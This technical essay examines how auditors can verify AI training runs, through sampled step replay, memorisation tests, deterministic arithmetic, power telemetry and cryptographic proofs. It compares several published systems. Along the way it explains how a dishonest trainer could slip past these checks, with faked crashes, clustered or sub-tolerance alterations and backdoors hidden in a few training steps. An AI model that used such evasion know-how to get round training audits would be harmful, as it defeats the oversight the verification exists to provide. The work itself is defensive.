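The auditor has to draw the steps to check last, because a trainer who knew them in advance could run those steps honestly and cheat on the rest. *OVIG* bases the draw on the trainer's published hashes and a public random value that appears afterwards. Without the random value, the trainer could keep making small changes to its evidence until the hashes produced a convenient draw.

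Replay can detect cheating that leaves the step count unchanged. If a trainer hid extra micro-batches in every step, a single replay would expose them.

Replay can check that the record's entries are true, but it can't reveal steps that are missing from the record. If the trainer stopped recording after step 100,000 but continued to step 120,000, all the recorded steps would replay correctly, and only the traffic would show the last 20,000. The auditor therefore also needs the count from the traffic to check that the record is complete.

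### How many steps to rerun

If the trainer altered a fraction *f* of the steps and the auditor reruns *k* steps chosen at random, the chance of missing every altered step is

$$P(\text{miss}) = (1-f)^k$$

With 1% of steps altered and 1,000 samples, the chance of missing every altered step is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 4.3 × 10⁻⁵ (one in 23,000). The length of the run hardly matters, so 1,000 samples would work just as well on a run ten times as long with 1% of its steps altered.

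A single altered step is much harder to find. Sampling *k* of the *T* steps catches it with probability *k*/*T*, so 1,000 samples from a run of 100,000 steps have only a 1% chance of catching it.

| Altered steps in a run of 100,000 | Replays needed for a 99% chance of catching at least one |
|---|---|
| all | 1 |
| 10,000 | 44 |
| 1,000 | about 460 |
| 100 | about 4,600 |
| 1 | 99,000 |

Random replay is therefore better suited to enforcing limits on compute than to finding sabotage. A trainer hiding a lot of compute inside the declared steps has to alter many of them. *OPEN-1B* points out that a backdoor, which makes a model misbehave when it sees a secret trigger, may need only a few training examples. Those examples could fit into a handful of steps.

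Storage also limits which steps an auditor can rerun. In the 512-GPU example, a checkpoint is about 700 GB if each of the 70 billion weights takes two bytes, plus eight for the optimizer. Saving one after every step would take 70,000 TB. Saving one every 100 steps would take 700 TB, but the auditor would then have to start from the last checkpoint before each selected step. Checking 1,000 randomly chosen steps would mean rerunning about 37,000, more than a third of the run.

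The auditor could instead rerun ten complete intervals of 100 steps. If the trainer had altered 1% of the steps at random, this would be as effective as sampling 1,000 separate steps. But if the trainer had put all 1,000 altered steps in a row, they would affect only ten of the 1,000 intervals, and ten randomly chosen intervals would have about a 10% chance of including an affected one. The auditor should therefore assume that altered steps are clustered and base the calculation on the number of intervals.

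Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues propose that the trainer keep the weights from only the most recent steps, so the auditor has to issue challenges during the run. For a model with 405 billion weights, storing the weights from the last 100 steps would take 81 TB. At five seconds per step, the auditor would have just over eight minutes to challenge a step before the trainer deleted the weights from that step.

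The steps around each reported crash and restart deserve more checking than a random sample would give them. A trainer who fakes 400 crashes and passes off new training as repeated steps leaves a break in the record at each crash, where the recorded weights don't follow from the previous ones. A random sample of 1,000 steps would miss all 400 breaks about 2% of the time, but rerunning the steps around a few of the reported restarts would find one.

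### Training transcripts and memorised data

Early proposals tried to avoid rerunning much of the training. In 2023, Shavit suggested that firmware on AI chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights in the chip's memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips, and the trainer would have to match each copy to a training transcript. Rerunning part of the training would then test whether the transcript could have produced those weights. This connects the transcript to particular chips, which rerunning the training alone doesn't do. However, the auditor has to trust the firmware, and many existing chips lack the necessary security features.

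*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) presents a test for the transcript that needs less computation. The paper reports that training lowers a language model's error on the most recent examples more than on similar text not used in training, and that the difference then fades. An auditor can therefore sample the data declared for one segment of the run and use it to test the checkpoints before and after that segment. If the model doesn't improve on the sample as expected, the trainer probably skipped some of the data.

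The effect appeared in GPT-2 and in models with up to a billion weights. The checks added as little as 1.3% of the original training compute, although suspicious segments still needed rerunning. The method also derives the starting weights and the order of the data from the dataset. Otherwise a trainer could forge a transcript, for instance one that starts from the finished weights and takes no steps.

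Choi and colleagues say their checks are not provably robust. One weakness is that a model trained on the declared data plus some secret data still memorizes the declared data. *Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) found that the memory test could not reliably detect such additions. Replay can detect them because the extra data changes the weights.

### Why two honest runs can give different weights

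Comparing weights after a replay is difficult because computers round numbers, so the order in which numbers are added can change the result. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits. If it adds 0.004 to 1.00, it rounds 1.004 to 1.00, and adding 0.004 a second time gives 1.00 again. But if it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.008, and 1.00 + 0.008 rounds to 1.01.

A GPU splits long sums among thousands of threads, and different models of GPU split them differently. In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) used three types of NVIDIA GPU with the same software, random seed and deterministic settings, and still got different weights. Over many steps, tiny differences can grow until an honest replay looks like a different run.

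Their solution is to calculate with extra precision and then round. When a value falls near the point where it could round either way, the trainer records the direction and the auditor copies it. This gave identical results on all three types of GPU, but only for small models, the largest of which was a version of GPT-2 with 117 million weights.

Replay is easier if the auditor uses the same hardware as the trainer. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues found that making training exactly repeatable slowed it by 1.6–8.2% for a 7-billion-weight Llama model on eight NVIDIA H100s. Most of the slowdown came from the backward pass of the attention blocks. The result suggests that exact replay could be practical for runs with sharded data parallelism, though eight GPUs are far fewer than a large run uses.

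Tensor parallelism is harder to make repeatable. According to the same paper, NVIDIA's fast method for all-reduces inside a server stops being deterministic when the data exceed 128 MB, and the deterministic alternatives lose 64–89% of the bandwidth. The tensor all-reduces in the 512-GPU example are 67 MB, but larger micro-batches could push them over the limit. The paper proposes writing special software for these exchanges.

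Getting the same result on different kinds of hardware slows training much more. *OPEN-1B* uses the RepOps library, which fixes the order of operations on processors from several manufacturers. On six servers with eight H100s each, training was 5.2 times slower than with ordinary PyTorch, even without hashing the weights. Gensyn used 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic to reduce the slowdown. The model's training error ended about 0.2 higher than that of a 16-bit PyTorch version, on a scale where the final error was about 2.6.

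The gradient exchange also became slower. Gensyn timed an all-reduce of 804 MB per GPU with NCCL and with its own deterministic method:

| Servers | NCCL | Deterministic method | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 485 ms | 548 ms | 1.13× |
| 4 | 767 ms | 1,218 ms | 1.59× |
| 6 | 798 ms | 2,824 ms | 3.54× |

The method did especially badly with six servers because it works in pairs, which suits powers of two. Each GPU exchanges its whole buffer with a partner, adds the two buffers together, and then repeats this with another partner. Gensyn's network was also slower than those of large clusters, so these ratios may not apply elsewhere.

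With 16 copies of the model, the method takes four rounds, so each GPU in the 512-GPU example would send 17.5 GB per step instead of 8.2 GB. Each step would still have one gradient exchange, but an auditor who used the ring formula would estimate that the model had 149 billion weights instead of 70 billion. The declared record therefore has to specify how the GPUs combine gradients.

### Who reruns the steps, and how close the match must be

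Exact matching lets anyone check a step, because any difference counts as a failure. Gensyn trained its 1.61-billion-weight model on 400 billion tokens over about a month. It published a hash for every step and a checkpoint every 100 steps. Hashing took about six of the 28 seconds in a typical step.

An auditor can replay a step on one processor, which does the work of all 48 GPUs in turn and adds the gradients in the cluster's original order. At the speed reported for a single server, one H100 would take about 15 minutes per step and more than two years for the whole run. Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check different steps.

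*OPEN-1B* claims that one final hash proves the training happened exactly as declared, but it does so only once someone has rerun the steps. RepOps is also proprietary, so auditors who rely on it have to trust software from the company they are checking.

Another approach is to have two organisations each carry out the whole run. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025), also from Gensyn, describes how a referee with little computing power can settle a disagreement between them. If their final hashes differ, the referee compares their checkpoints to find where they first diverged. In a run of 100,000 steps with 100 checkpoints, this narrows the search to 1,000 steps. Both organisations rerun those steps and save more checkpoints, which narrows it to ten, then rerun those ten to find the step in dispute. They then compare hashes of each operation in that step, and the referee recalculates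 the first operation on which they disagree.

Having a second trainer repeat the run can reveal a single altered step, which random sampling would probably miss, but at least one of the two trainers must be honest. Repeating the run doubles the GPU time, and the reproducible arithmetic needed to compare the runs adds more. An early version of RepOps, which provides this arithmetic, made training a 1-billion-weight Llama model on an A100 GPU take 67% longer, so the two runs together would take about 3.3 times the GPU time of one ordinary run. Arun and colleagues tested RepOps only with 32-bit numbers on single GPUs. For a frontier model, the trainer would also have to share the model's design with a second organisation that owns a comparable cluster.

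*OVIG* accepts small differences when training is rerun, so it doesn't need special arithmetic. The experimenters measured how much gradients varied when ten types of GPU ran the same training honestly and used the measurements to set limits, which they then tripled. The committee rejects any rerun interval whose differences exceed these limits. With checkpoints 2,000 steps apart, the audit added 14.3% to the computation and caught every attack in the experiments.

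Attackers who knew the limits could still make changes small enough to pass, but in the tests these changes were too small to manipulate the model as intended. The experiments continued the training of four existing language and image models, including one with 4 billion weights. The method requires a majority of the committee to be honest and does not cover attacks on the optimizer's stored data.

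Using tolerances risks false accusations. When the experimenters applied limits from one training set-up to another, honest intervals failed 0.055% of the time on average. At that rate, an auditor who checked 1,000 honest intervals would have a 42% chance of seeing at least one failure. An auditor should therefore run more checks after a single failure before imposing any penalty.

Liu and Sharma move the checks into the training run. After every update, their software multiplies the weights by fixed matrices to produce a much smaller summary, then hashes it into a signed chain. A trainer who swapped in different weights between two steps would have to change a great many of them to keep the summary the same. The software also reruns a random 1% of updates during training.

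If a trainer altered 1,000 updates, the chance that the software would rerun none of them is again 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰. On models with up to 2 billion weights, split across two GPUs, training took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory.

The main weakness is that the checking program runs on the trainer's own computers. The practical version disguises the program's code and assumes that the trainer can't copy or alter it. That may be good enough for a public leaderboard, but a regulator shouldn't rely on it against a company or government with skilled engineers and full control of the machines. Replacing the disguised program with a cryptographic proof would remove the assumption but would take more computation.

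| System | Largest model tested | Reported cost | What the auditor has to trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Verde* | 8 billion weights (fine-tuning) | 67% slower for a 1-billion-weight model, and at least two complete runs | one honest trainer |
| *OVIG* | 4 billion weights, mostly frozen | 14.3% more computing | an honest committee majority and sound limits |
| *OPEN-1B* | 1.61 billion weights | 5–7 times slower than PyTorch | the RepOps library and whoever reruns the steps |
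| *Training Witnesses* | 2 billion weights | up to 19% slower, 11% more memory | a disguised program on the trainer's computers |

These figures are not directly comparable, because the experiments used different hardware and baselines. All of the models have far fewer than the 70 billion weights in the 512-GPU example.

### When a mismatch comes from faulty hardware

A failed replay doesn't prove that the trainer cheated. A faulty GPU can return a wrong number without reporting an error, and an honest trainer will then record weights that a working GPU can't reproduce. The next step starts from the wrong weights but otherwise follows the declared procedure, so it replays correctly. A dishonest trainer who altered one step would leave the same pattern.

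The auditor should first rerun the step on another machine to rule out a fault in the auditing equipment. If the two replays match each other but not the record, the auditor can look for the operation where the results diverge, as Arun and colleagues do. A hardware fault would probably begin in one GPU's calculation, whereas undeclared data would affect the results from the start of the forward pass. The auditor can make this comparison only if the trainer kept hashes of values computed during the step, as well as of the weights at the end.

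Faults also affect how many mismatches an auditor should require before accusing a trainer. Suppose, for illustration, that one step in 10,000 contains an undetected error. An auditor who reran 1,000 steps of an honest run would have about a 10% chance of finding at least one mismatch, but a 0.5% chance of finding two or more. If the auditor required two mismatches, a trainer who had altered 1% of the steps would escape accusation about once in 2,000 audits instead of once in 23,000. That increase seems acceptable in exchange for far fewer false accusations.

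Restarts give an honest trainer a chance to find such errors before the audit. Gensyn's run had seven segments, and each restarted from an earlier checkpoint and repeated some steps. The company compared the hashes of the repeated steps with the original hashes to check that the run had resumed correctly. An auditor could ask for the same comparison after every crash without requiring any extra computation.

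### Power use and GPU telemetry

Training also leaves traces outside the network. GPUs use more electricity when calculating than when waiting for data, so a cluster that trains synchronously may draw less power during each gradient exchange.

Suppose each GPU in the 512-GPU example draws 600 watts while computing and 300 watts during the half-second exchange. The cluster's power demand would fall by about 154 kilowatts once every five seconds. A meter that took ten readings per second would record about five low readings per step, and the auditor could count the dips. If the meter reported only one average per minute, each average would cover 12 steps.

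The auditor could install the meter on the cluster's power supply, where it would not depend on the trainer's software. The meter might also detect training that the taps miss, such as steps inside a single rack or the local steps of DiLoCo. If the meter recorded 120,000 regular dips in power but the taps recorded only 100,000 gradient exchanges, the auditor would have reason to look for training behind an unmonitored switch.

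Counting the dips would often be harder than this example suggests. If the GPUs keep computing while they exchange gradients, the dip shrinks or disappears. Pipelines can cause other dips as they fill and drain, the power draws of several jobs on one supply blur together, and batteries can smooth out short changes. Power readings also don't show which servers exchanged data, so they are better for cross-checking flow records than for replacing them.

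Power is also a poor measure of how much useful arithmetic the GPUs perform. In Gensyn's run, the GPUs drew about half their maximum power on average but achieved only about 5% of their peak arithmetic rate. An auditor who assumed that half the power meant half the peak rate would have overestimated the compute about tenfold. *OPEN-1B* reports only average and peak power, so it doesn't show whether individual steps would have been visible in the power draw.

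GPU telemetry is more detailed and can include power draw, temperature, memory use and how busy the arithmetic units are, which could help an auditor separate computing from waiting. But, like NCCL's logs, the readings normally reach the auditor through the trainer's computers. Signed readings would help if the auditor trusted the firmware. Shavit's proposed weight snapshots would be more informative than ordinary telemetry, because the auditor could match them to a particular training run.

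### How replay compares with a cryptographic proof

A cryptographic proof could give the same assurance as a replay without showing the auditor the weights or data, but it still requires far more computation than a replay.

| Evidence | What a successful check establishes | Main cost | What the auditor learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count alone | monitored servers made the declared number of gradient exchanges | taps and flow records | the layout, speed and approximate size of the model |
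| Count with power readings or telemetry | the GPUs were also active in a matching rhythm | fast meters or trusted firmware | also when different parts of the cluster were busy |
| Count with replay | the sampled steps followed from the declared data and weights | reruns, storage and repeatable arithmetic | also the weights and data for the sampled steps |
| Cryptographic proof | the proved steps followed the declared computation | about 1,000 times the original step in current fine-tuning systems | only what the proof makes public |

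The 512-GPU run takes about 71,000 GPU-hours. Rerunning 1,000 of its steps would take about 700 more. If repeatable arithmetic slowed the whole run by 1.6–8.2%, that would add 1,100–5,800 GPU-hours, so preparing for the replay would take more GPU-hours than the replay itself. Proving the same 1,000 steps at a thousand times their original compute would take about 710,000 GPU-hours, ten times as much as the entire run.

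The factor of a thousand is the fine-tuning figure from Xia and colleagues, so the factor for full training could be higher. Proofs also need a lot of memory. For one fine-tuning step on a model with 7 billion weights, the software allocates about 2.9 TB in total, and it fits on an 80 GB GPU only because it handles one layer at a time.

Most current systems also convert the model to a simpler number format before proving the computation. The proof therefore covers a slightly different calculation from the one the GPU performed, which is a serious limitation for checking what a cluster actually did. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues want to prove the GPU's own arithmetic, but they have not yet built their system.

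Some proofs are faster because they don't check each training step. Xia and colleagues describe one showing that a finished model reaches a claimed score on inputs chosen by the auditor. It takes about two minutes for a model with 13 billion weights, however long the training lasted, because it doesn't examine the training. It therefore can't show how many steps the trainer ran.

Replay exposes more of the trainer's secrets. Choi and colleagues assume that the auditor can see the weights and training data and will keep them safe. *OVIG* does not keep the evidence in a disputed interval private. A commercial trainer might accept replay only on isolated computers that release nothing but the result of each comparison.

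Like replay, a proof covers only the steps in the record, so the traffic count would still be needed even if proofs took little compute. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues include network observation in their design partly because the trainer produces all the other evidence.
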